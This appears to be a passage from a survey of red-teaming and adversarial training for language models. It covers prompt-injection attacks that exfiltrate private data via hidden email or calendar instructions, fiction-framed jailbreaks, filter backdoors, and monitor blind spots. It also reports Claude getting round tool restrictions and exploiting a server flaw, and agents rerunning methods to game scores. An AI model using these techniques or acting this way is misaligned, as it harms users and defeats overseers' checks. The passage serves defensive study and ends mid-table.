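The fourth row is a harder test. OpenAI measured how often each attack worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out whole datasets and one kind of work, coding with tools. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. Some errors may come from mistaken labels or ambiguous tasks, which OpenAI says make a perfect score impossible on some tests.

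The perfect result against people's attacks is the only one in the table that is fully independent of GPT-Red. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks, which had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios against the much weaker GPT-5.1. None of the five tests had people write new attacks against GPT-5.6.

OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce the model's general abilities, and that the model did not become safer simply by refusing legitimate requests. It also says that robustness is far from solved. GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks over several turns and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, so the results are strongest for prompt injections in text.

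### Keeping joint training stable

Joint training can fail if one side becomes much stronger than the other. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, studied how to prevent this. Their method, AdvGRPO, was developed at Microsoft. It uses a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which has a model make several attempts at the same task and compares their scores:

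advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attacks succeed, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. When both models start without special training, attacks soon fail this consistently, because resisting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one.

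AdvGRPO therefore trains the attacker alone first. The two models then take turns, each learning for ten steps while the other stays fixed. The target earns rewards for resisting the attacker on harmful requests, which make up half of its training requests, and for being helpful on the harmless other half. The attacker has several scores, including one for keeping to its goal, and the algorithm puts them on the same scale before adding them so that no single score dominates the total.

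AdvGame's developers had found GRPO unstable for this purpose. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their precautions by removing them one at a time, with three runs of each version. Training stayed stable every time, and the target kept answering harmless requests. But the average success rate of WildJailbreak's attacks rose from 21.8% to 32.1% without the attacker's head start, and to 30.4% without the common scale. The size of both effects is uncertain because the results varied so much between runs (the standard deviations were about 17 and 15 percentage points).

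The next table compares methods on the same target, Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns of figures show attack success rates, and the last shows the share of harmless XSTest requests that the target answered.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | "Do Anything Now" | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
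| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGame stopped the most attacks but refused many more harmless requests than AdvGRPO. Using a larger attacker made AdvGRPO's target safer but caused some over-refusal. The target answered 88.8% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests, down from 95.6% with the smaller attacker.

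The comparison is less certain than it looks because each AdvGRPO row comes from a single training run and the figures for the other two methods come from AdvGame's developers. In Self-RedTeam's latest results, which are much better than the ones here, the same target answers 96.0% of XSTest's harmless requests, and "Do Anything Now" attacks succeed 22.2% of the time. The two sources give nearly the same results for the untrained model, so the difference probably comes from the version of Self-RedTeam used in each.

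AdvGRPO's attackers were still repetitive, almost always disguising the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried rewarding less predictable word choices, but this changed only the wording and sometimes the setting, not the basic trick. It also lowered the attackers' success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. They suspect that this narrow range of attacks explains why the trained target still failed on about a quarter of the "Do Anything Now" prompts, and suggest rewarding new strategies or training against several targets.

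The test of word choices used an attacker trained against an unchanging target, GPT-4.1. The result fits OpenAI's finding that training against a single target encourages the attacker to repeat itself, but the test didn't measure how much training the target as well would help.

### Protection against other kinds of attack

A repair is more useful if it also works against attacks that the attacker never tried. To test this, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, gave their attacker no examples of jailbreaks. The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model, had to discover through reinforcement learning how to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would answer them. Its reward was

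reward = quality of the harmful answer × match with the original request

where both numbers run from 0 to 1 and a refusal makes the first one 0. Multiplying them stops the attacker from earning much by changing the subject. If a rewrite gets a detailed answer (0.9) to a different question (0.1), its reward is 0.09, whereas averaging the two numbers would give 0.5.

The researchers then trained the target on the successful rewrites. GRPO alone raised the refusal rate on these rewrites only from 0% to 48%, because the target complied with almost all of them at first and so had few refusals to learn from. Next, they sampled many responses from the partly trained model, kept the best refusals, and trained the model to imitate both these refusals and helpful answers to ordinary requests.

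The jointly trained target was tested on five kinds of attack that neither model had trained on. Its answers were scored from 0 to 1, with refusals scoring 0 and other answers scoring higher if they were specific and convincing. The average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a reduction of 43%. The reduction was smallest for translation into less common languages, where the score on one of the two test sets rose from 0.040 to 0.115. PAIR, an attack that reads each refusal and tries again, remained fairly effective.

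As a control, Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated the target's training with attacks from PAIR instead of their own attacker. This reduced the average score by 29%, but most of the improvement was on PAIR itself. On the other four kinds of attack, which were new to both targets, the average fell by 51% after training on CHASE's attacks and only 9% after training on PAIR's. This is good evidence that the variety of attacks matters. It is weaker evidence about joint training, since at that point the attacker had trained only once, and the target once on the results.

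The researchers then had the two models respond to each other for two more rounds. The average score fell to 0.162 and then to 0.115, which was 76% below the original score. No control group received the same amount of extra training on attacks from the first attacker, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from the attacker's adaptation.

Over the same three rounds, the attacker's own success rate rose from 51% to 76% as it got past refusals more often. But the target's answers became vaguer and less convincing, and their average quality-weighted score fell from 0.47 to 0.22. Counting successes alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the target was getting worse.

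The repair had serious side effects. After the first round, the target refused none of 100 ordinary requests but answered only 44% of XSTest's harmless requests that sound dangerous, and only 8% of those set in a game or a story. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation and reasoning, dropped from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the refusals on the grounds that the target learned to distrust fictional framings, which many jailbreaks use. But that distrust would make the assistant much less useful to a novelist or a games designer.

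Differences in harmless training data may explain why CHASE's target refused so much more than AdvGRPO's. CHASE used no harmless requests during reinforcement learning and only ordinary ones in the later imitation stage. AdvGRPO trained its target throughout reinforcement learning on plainly worded harmless requests from WildJailbreak that resemble harmful ones.

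## Do repairs hold against new attacks?

Whether a repair seems to work depends on how much the test attacks differ from the training data. Suppose a shop's AI assistant promised a 90-day refund because a customer claimed that "a member of staff agreed", and the shop then trained it on a corrected reply. The shop can test the repair in four ways.

| Test | What the shop sends | What a good result shows |
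|---|---|---|
| Same prompts | The customer's original message | The assistant can handle this message, or it got lucky |
| Rewordings | The same false claim in new words | The assistant learned more than a reply to one message |
| Unseen attack types | A different trick, such as an instruction hidden in a product review | The protection extends to tricks outside the training data |
| Adaptive attacker | Whatever a red-teamer tries after reading the repaired assistant's replies | Making the assistant fail now takes more effort |

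Testing a repaired model on a fixed list of attacks can make the repair look more effective than it is, even if the attack types are new to the model, because nobody designed those attacks against the repaired model.

### Why retesting old failures flatters a repair

Suppose a red team sends 100 prompts to a model once each, and each has a 20% chance of causing a failure. About 20 prompts will fail. If the red team sends those 20 again, about 16 will pass, even though the model hasn't changed, because they failed the first time partly by chance.

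The size of this error depends on how much the prompts differ. If p is a prompt's own failure rate, then

expected failure rate on the retest = average of p² / average of p

where the averages cover all the prompts in the original test. In the example, this is 0.04 / 0.2, or 20%. If 20 of the prompts always failed and the other 80 never did, the first test would also find 20 failures, but all 20 would fail again. One response per prompt cannot distinguish these two cases.

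Real models are somewhere in between. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to each of four open models 20 times, at several levels of randomness. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Some of these changes were the judge's mistakes, which cause the same problem, because a harmless response that the judge flagged by chance will probably pass next time.

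As a control, the developer should send the selected prompts to the unrepaired model again, as many times as to the repaired one. If the unrepaired model now fails on 4 of the 20 prompts and the repaired model on 1, the training accounts for the fall from 4 to 1, not from 20 to 1. A difference this small could also be due to chance, so the developer should collect many responses to each prompt.

A developer who already has many responses from the unrepaired model can use half of the responses to choose the prompts and the other half to measure the starting failure rate. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* when they compared how often the same jailbreaks worked on different models.

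A single retest can also miss a failure that has become rare, which an attacker could still trigger by sending the prompt many times. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that measured jailbreak success rose with the number of responses per prompt, and that much of the rise came from the first few extra responses. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting how failures accumulate over repeated attempts.

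### Timing attacks on a story filter

In an early test with adaptive attackers, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research (2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*) timed how long people needed to find a failure. A language model added one sentence to short pieces of fan fiction, and a classifier blocked any sentence it flagged as describing an injury to a character. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

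The researchers trained the classifier on three kinds of attack. Contractors first wrote examples by hand, and GPT-3 then paraphrased the successful ones. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

| Classifier | Time to find a failure by hand | Time with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
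| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, but a contractor with the tool could still find one in under half an hour. Testing only with old attacks would have made the final classifier look more robust, because it resisted most attacks that had fooled earlier versions. The new attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that the remaining weaknesses existed before the training.

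The failures that remained were often milder. One attack on the original classifier made it clear that a character had lost a hand. In one of the worst examples from a sample of attacks on the final classifier, a dead woman sees her father in the afterlife, which only implies that he has died too. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they could still get direct injuries past the classifier. So the examples may have been milder partly because of how the contractors attacked, and not only because of what the classifier had learned.

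Adversarial training did not measurably change the classifier's performance on ordinary stories. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in a random sample of about 100,000 examples. Both blocked about a quarter of the harmless examples, because Ziegler and colleagues had set a very strict threshold. Blocking that many did little damage in a story generator, which can try another sentence, but it would be a serious problem in an assistant that has to answer a particular question.

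### Gemini and prompt injection

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models against a much more powerful adaptive attacker. In the test, a user asks the model to summarise an email or a calendar event in which the attacker has hidden an instruction. The instruction tells the model to send the attacker private information, such as the user's passport number. An attack counts as a success only if the model calls the right function with the right information.

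Three algorithms searched for attacks:

- *Actor-Critic* has one model write an attack and another suggest improvements, based on how likely the target is to obey.
- *Beam Search* adds random tokens to an instruction and keeps those that make the target more likely to obey.
- *TAP* (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) writes several versions of an attack and keeps those that bring the target closest to making the desired function call. It only needs to see the target's output.

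The researchers then tried each attack in 500 new conversations containing different private information, so the attacks had to work on passport numbers that were not known in advance. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defences, at least one algorithm succeeded in more than 70% of conversations in every scenario. Finding a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

#### Replayed and adapted attacks

The researchers next tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0. Four changed the model's prompt, and the other four tried to detect attacks. In the static test, the algorithms searched for attacks on the undefended model, and the researchers replayed those attacks against each defence. In the adaptive test, the algorithms searched with the defence in place. The table shows the highest success rate among the three algorithms in the calendar scenario.

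| Defence | Type | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain prompt injection and give examples | Prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Mark outside text as untrusted | Prompt | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrase outside text | Prompt | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warn against revealing private data, after the outside text | Prompt | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Flag improbable text | Detector | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Ask the same model to check for an attack | Detector | 44.2% | 66.2% |
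| Compare the response with the outside text | Detector | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Compare the response with the user's request | Detector | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The adaptive version of an attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 of 24 comparisons. Some differences were much larger than those in the table. When the model's prompt marked outside text as untrusted, the static version of Actor-Critic succeeded 18.0% of the time and the adaptive version 82.4%.

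Attacks adapted to a defence sometimes succeeded less often than replayed ones. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search algorithm poor feedback without making the model much safer. A real attacker can try both kinds of attack, so the higher of the two success rates is the better guide to the risk. For the detector that compares the response with the outside text, the 14.8% success rate in the adaptive test is weak evidence of protection, because replayed attacks succeeded 68.2% of the time.

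The two strongest defences have limits too. A warning against revealing private data may stop the assistant from sharing information even when the user wants it shared. Shi and colleagues also caution that the warning and the detectors may be well suited only to this simple test, in which the attacker needs one extra function call.

#### Training Gemini 2.5 on attacks

For Gemini 2.5, the researchers added adversarial training. They generated varied conversations involving many tools and kinds of private information. They then gave a model attacks from the three search algorithms as examples, and it wrote thousands more.

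The researchers collected corrected responses by running the successful attacks again with the warning in place and keeping responses that carried out the user's request while ignoring the attack. They trained Gemini 2.5 to imitate these responses and also trained it on attacks with reinforcement learning. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function, so the calendar tests show whether the repair carried over to a new tool.

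The next table compares Gemini 2.0 with Gemini 2.5, both without external defences. The algorithms searched for new attacks on each model.

| Attack | Email, 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. But attackers can choose which attack to use, and one who chose TAP would still have succeeded in almost 95% of the calendar conversations.

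The improvement in the calendar scenario shows that some of the protection carried over to an unfamiliar tool. It does not show protection against unseen attack types, because the same three algorithms had supplied the starting attacks for the training data.

A static test gave a much better impression of Gemini 2.5's robustness. Shi and colleagues replayed attacks optimised for Gemini 2.0 in 1,799 prompts, using tools that were not in the adversarial training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had run only this test.

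Some of the fall from 92% to 18% may also have come from changing the model rather than the adversarial training. Chang and colleagues tested models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The best of 91 attack templates for one model was also the best for the other in only 27% of comparisons. The figure was 67% when the models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed for later training. These models were small, but the result suggests that attacks chosen for one generation of a model may be poorly suited to the next, even without a repair.

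Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of ordinary ability from adversarial training. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between models' answers, which put it level with other leading models at the time. This is good evidence that the training did no serious damage, but there could still be a small loss, since they give no score for the same model without adversarial training.

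#### Why training alone was not enough

Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is necessary but not sufficient. Developers can train on known attacks, but they cannot list every possible attack or measure protection against attacks that nobody has invented. Greater ability does not solve the problem either. Models that follow instructions better were sometimes easier to attack, because they were also better at following the attacker's instructions.

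The researchers therefore recommend several layers of defence. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had reduced it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so the warning probably provided most of the protection in this test. Another layer could be a system such as CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted component.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks can bypass published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Training has improved since then, but even GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, failed on between 11% and almost half of the hardest ones held out from training.

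### Ten repairs by automated researchers

The results look more encouraging in Chen and colleagues' 2026 study, in which Claude searched for repairs to ten kinds of failure. Five Claude agents worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. The agents could see each other's results and continued for up to 48 hours.

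For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. Chen and colleagues measured progress as

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

and combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean, which rewards consistent improvement. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks scores zero.

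Chen and colleagues report these results for the benchmarks the agents worked on. They then tested the best method for each failure on a held-out benchmark that the agents had no information about.

| Failure | Gap closed | What the held-out benchmark tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a score instead of doing what the user wants) | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | New situations that reward deception |
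| Prompt injection | 79% | Attacks on an agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | A different family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Cases under a different regulation |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from the same benchmark |
| Hallucination (claims that a source does not support) | 40% | Whether summaries match their sources |
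| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Longer conversations built on false premises |

The repaired models did better than the originals on all ten held-out benchmarks. The tests for jailbreaks and prompt injection were more demanding because they used unfamiliar attacks or settings, while new games from a familiar benchmark are closer to rewordings. Variety in the original benchmarks also mattered, since a repair based on only one of them did not generalise.

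Chen and colleagues then tested the repairs with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents a scenario and talks to the target model. The conversations had one, three or five turns, and a judge scored the worst behaviour in each. The repaired models did better for almost every failure and conversation length. The Petri results are stronger evidence than the held-out benchmark results because the researchers had used the benchmarks, but not Petri, to choose which repairs to test further.

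The methods also worked when the researchers used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. A method found on a small model, where experiments take less compute, may therefore be useful on a bigger one, although the largest model in this test had only about 14 billion parameters.

#### The cost to ordinary ability

The researchers rejected repairs that clearly reduced scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Their tests were small, though, so a score could fall by roughly 11 points before a repair failed the check. All ten repairs lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The repair for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Each drop could be due to chance, but the fall in all ten cases suggests that the repairs did make instruction following worse.

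None of those three tests measured over-refusal. It needs its own held-out test, because Skye and Eam's repair exceeded its over-refusal limit only on new questions.

#### Comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety research up to eight hours each to propose repairs for seven of the ten failures. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, compared with 85% for Claude's best methods over several runs. The best human proposal came much closer to Claude's result.

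The comparison favours Claude because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Claude's score for each failure was also the best of about 150 attempts and, like the results for the retested prompts, may be partly due to luck. Some agents tried to exploit this by rerunning the same method in the hope of a higher score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 attempts that Chen and colleagues classed as cheating. None of the 39 became a reported result.

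#### Repairing a stronger model

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best repair, which used only about 2,400 examples, had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, had closed 72%. Here, though, Claude had used Petri to choose the repair, so the 65% is not a held-out result.

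### Why both results can be right

Chen and colleagues measured how a repaired model behaves across many situations, most of which nobody had selected to make it fail, while Shi and colleagues measured how often a repaired model fails against the best attack a search can find. A repair can greatly improve a model's average behavior while barely changing its behavior in the worst case.

Suppose training reduces the failure rate across a wide range of attacks from 10% to 0.1%. A test with a fixed set of 500 attacks would find about 50 failures before the repair and probably none or one afterwards. But an attacker who made 2,000 independent attempts would have an 86% chance of finding at least one failure. An attacker who learned from the model's replies would probably need fewer attempts, and could then reuse the successful attack on other users.

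The Gemini results show this difference within a single model. Gemini 2.5 resisted most of the attacks developed for Gemini 2.0, but TAP could still find a new attack that worked nearly every time in the calendar scenario. The studies could therefore disagree even if they had used the same model and training method.

The more important measurement depends on the type of failure. Most users who receive a sycophantic or unsupported answer were not trying to cause one, so an average over realistic conversations reasonably indicates how often this will happen. But in prompt injection, the attacker chooses the input and can keep trying inputs until one works.

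The models that Claude repaired still need to be tested against an adaptive search such as TAP. Petri's auditor can respond to the target over up to five turns of conversation, but it does not use thousands of queries to refine one attack, as the algorithms did against Gemini.

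## Which failures does automated red-teaming miss?

An automated attacker that adapts to its target can still miss failures. It pursues goals that people choose, can try only the attacks its model can write, and counts only the failures its judge recognizes. Anvil, an automated red-teaming system that Anthropic built from Claude and announced in November 2026, is a good test case because Anthropic compared it with people attacking the same safeguards.

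One comparison tested people and Anvil, an automated red-teaming system, on eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of the filters that protect Anthropic's public models. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than people did in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and an equally severe one in the other, according to a Chinese news report on the announcement, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's past safety targets, gives the same result. The people were taking part in bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses, and had weeks or months, while Anvil needed 24 to 48 hours. In one bounty, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions.

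These results compare only the most severe jailbreak that each side found for each question. Anvil missed some kinds of jailbreak that people found, which this comparison doesn't show.

### Goals nobody listed

An automated attacker usually starts from a goal. The shop's red team might list false refund promises, leaked addresses and dangerous product advice as goals, but not think to include signing customers up for a paid delivery plan without asking them. The attacker would get no reward for causing that failure and would probably never report it.

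Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives real examples of behaviour that a red team might not think to list. Claude sometimes used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. In other cases, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

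A broader goal, such as "make the model get around a restriction", would cover several of these cases. But the judge's verdicts would be less reliable, because it would need information about which restrictions apply on each website and which actions the user has permitted. A red team that cannot define the failure in advance can start by reading a wide sample of the model's outputs, as Casper and colleagues did.

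People chose the goals for Anvil's published tests. Its success on goals involving biological weapons, hacking and extracting hidden reasoning is not evidence that it can find sycophancy or bad medical advice.

### Attacks that the attacker doesn't produce

Anthropic's researchers compared samples of the attack records from Anvil and from the human testers. Claude described the attack strategies and grouped them into 54 kinds. Both Anvil and the testers used 30 of these, only the testers used another 18, and only Anvil used the remaining 6. Anvil missed more than a third of the 48 kinds that the testers used, even though it almost always found the more severe jailbreak.

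The strategies Anvil missed were often weaker. The median score was 0.38 for strategies that only people used and 0.65 for those that only Anvil used. Of the 30 kinds of strategy that both used, Anvil had the higher average score on 21. But some of the strategies that only people used may have scored much higher than the median, and a strategy that scores badly against today's filter could work against the next one.

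The counts are approximate. Anvil might have used some of the 18 missing strategies in records outside the sample, and grouping the strategies differently would have changed all the numbers.

Some strategies probably escaped both sides. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many they catch twice. The same formula gives a rough estimate here:

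estimated total = (found by people × found by Anvil) / found by both

People found 48 kinds and Anvil found 36, with 30 in common, so the estimated total is 48 × 36 / 30, or about 58, which would leave about four kinds that neither side found. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes the two searches were independent. People and Claude are both likely to think of the obvious strategies, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Researchers can also give Anvil strategies to start from, which would have the same effect if people had already used them.

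#### Limits of tools and models

An attacker's tools affect what it can find. Anthropic compared Anvil with its best earlier system on 124 hacking tasks in a simulated environment, giving both a similar budget. The earlier system could return to a previous point in a conversation, but it lacked Anvil's tools for testing a filter's reactions and exploring complex strategies. It got the protected model to complete 75 tasks, while Anvil succeeded on 118. At least 43 tasks therefore looked safe in the earlier system's results even though an attack existed.

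A red team can also miss failures because of the attack methods it chooses. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated jailbreak on 7,826 harmful goals, and three judge models re-examined every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises had almost stopped working, so a red team that used only those would have found very little. Most of the remaining failures came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts.

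Safety training can also limit the attacker. Anthropic found that Anvil generally succeeded more often when a stronger Claude model powered it. But when the researchers switched on that model's safeguards, they blocked up to 97% of the red-teaming sessions, most at the first request. Outside researchers with access only to a protected model would probably find fewer failures than Anthropic does, and might conclude that the target is safer than it is.

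Some failures depend on an input that nobody would guess. For example, someone who tampers with a filter's training data could teach it to let through any request that contains a secret phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to type it. A study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* examines when such a backdoor would escape red-teamers who can see only the filter's behaviour.

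### Failures the judge doesn't count

A strict definition of success can exclude attacks that would matter in practice. In another of Anthropic's tests, two teams of outside experts tried to make protected models complete hacking tasks. They attempted 22 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. Anthropic's definition required the protected model to carry out every step itself. Its review found that nine of the 11 didn't qualify, because the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run attack code. Anvil met the definition in all 24 combinations, taking between half an hour and 3.5 hours.

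Anthropic's rule is reasonable for measuring how well one model's safeguards work, since an unprotected model might have done all the difficult work. But real attackers can also use two models, getting help with the hardest step from the protected one and doing the rest with the other. A red team following the rule would never count this as a failure. Recording what the protected model contributed would show whether the combination was more dangerous than the unprotected model alone.

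A judge can also misclassify a response, as Jev did when it confidently passed harmful answers, so the judge needs to be tested separately. SLEIGHT-Bench, another project on Anthropic's blog, collects transcripts designed to exploit the blind spots of systems that monitor AI models.

### Rare responses to plain requests

An attacker may find the right prompt and still miss the failure if the model gives a harmful answer only occasionally. If 1% of its answers to a request are harmful, 16 independent responses have a 15% chance of including one, and 64 have a 47% chance. Most of the responses will be similar refusals, so a developer may use a lot of computing power and learn very little.

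*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* describes a more efficient search, in which the prompt stays the same and the algorithm looks for responses that differ from one another:

1. The target model begins 1,024 responses to a plainly worded harmful request and stops each one after 64 tokens.
2. The algorithm selects 256 of these beginnings that are both plausible and different from each other.
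3. The model adds 64 tokens to each, and the algorithm selects 64 of them.
4. The model adds another 128 tokens, and the algorithm selects 16. The model then finishes these 16 responses.

At each selection, the algorithm looks for the group with the highest value of

average quality + λ × average distance between pairs

The algorithm scores a response's quality by the probability the target model assigns to its tokens, which helps exclude gibberish. It calculates distance from embeddings, and λ sets the weight given to variety. Since refusals tend to resemble each other, the algorithm can discard most of them early and keep beginnings that lead to other kinds of responses. It selects these beginnings without a judge, so a judge's blind spots cannot affect the search.

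The researchers tested four open models on 100 requests from each of four public datasets. An attack succeeded if at least one of the finished responses was harmful. The table shows the average success rates.

| Finished responses per request | Ordinary sampling | Varied sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45% | 83% |
| 64 | 70% | 96% |

The largest differences were on Llama-2-7b-chat. With 16 ordinary responses per AdvBench request, testing revealed a failure for only 9% of the requests, compared with 77% for 16 varied responses. Generating 1,024 complete ordinary responses per request raised the 9% to 73%. The model could therefore give harmful answers to most of these requests without a jailbreak, but a test with a few ordinary responses per request would have missed nearly all of them.

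The comparison is fair if the main constraint is reading the finished responses, but not if it is computing power. Varied sampling with 16 finished responses generates up to about 94,000 tokens per request, because it starts many responses that it later abandons. Generating all 1,024 responses in full would take more than 500,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling generates at most about 8,000 tokens for 16 responses. Even so, the 16 varied responses succeeded more often than 64 ordinary ones, which take up to about 33,000 tokens.

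The failures also helped correct the models. The attack success rate was 24% after training on harmful responses from varied sampling, compared with 36% after training on harmful responses from ordinary sampling. However, the four models were from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, and newer models with stronger safety training may have fewer of these hidden failures.

A failure can also be rare because few users send the kind of request that causes it. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of ordinary requests that lead a model to break the written description of how it should behave. They want each category to be general enough to occur in real use and specific enough to cause the failure reliably. They argue that static tests miss rare failures, and that methods that optimise a single prompt produce text users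 are unlikely to write.

### Failures outside the model

Some failures don't require any attack on the model. Suppose the shop's assistant correctly refuses to promise late refunds and forwards each claim to staff with a short summary. If the staff approve every claim because the summaries look official, the shop still loses money. Every reply follows the rules, so a judge that reads only the replies would find no failure.

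The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a real case in which a setting meant only for internal use stopped Anthropic's bioweapon filters from blocking contractors' exchanges with its models. Roughly 50,000 people had this access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting also switched off the logging of flagged exchanges, so finding them later required searching the original transcripts. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and according to Anthropic, someone with dangerous intentions could probably have got a job at one of those companies before April 2026.

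Attacking the filters would not have revealed this problem, because the contractors would still have had unfiltered access even if every one of Anvil's attacks had failed. A review of who could change the settings, and what happened when they did, might have found it.

Combining models can create failures too. Another study on Anthropic's blog compared individual AI agents with "AI organizations", teams of agents working towards a shared goal. The teams' solutions were more effective but less aligned. A developer who tests each agent alone could miss this difference.

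#### The sociotechnical critique

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI developers have narrowed the meaning of red-teaming. The practice began with Prussian war games in the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces represented the enemy. Military and intelligence organisations later used it to challenge their own assumptions, especially after failures such as the September 11 attacks. In AI, it usually means looking for flaws in a finished model. The paper's critique is *sociotechnical*, meaning that it concerns how people, organisations and technology interact.

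Majumdar and colleagues propose red-teaming at two levels, the model and the system. Anvil automates the first. System-level red-teaming covers seven stages, from the first idea for a product to its retirement. At the first stage, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI and who might be worse off if the product succeeds. At the design stage, it would ask how people might come to rely on the system too much, and that question could have exposed the shop's problem with refund summaries. The team would include legal, policy and subject experts as well as engineers.

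The paper argues its case without testing whether such a team finds more failures. The contractor case supports its main point, since the failure was in the arrangements around the model. But system-level red-teaming is much harder to measure, because nobody can replay a product's history 500 times and calculate a success rate. Some of the proposed questions also overlap with ordinary risk assessment.

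The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also criticizes pre-release tests for not reliably predicting how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

### Do test results match real use?

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

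Anthropic compared its tests of one set of safeguards with real attacks on them. Its models write out reasoning that users are not supposed to see, and the safeguards are filters meant to stop attackers from extracting it. As Anthropic improved these filters, it replayed fixed attacks, let Anvil adapt its attacks to each version, and calculated how often extraction succeeded in real traffic. For the adaptive test, the table gives the number of requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak.

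| Measure | Earlier filters | Later filters |
|---|---|---|
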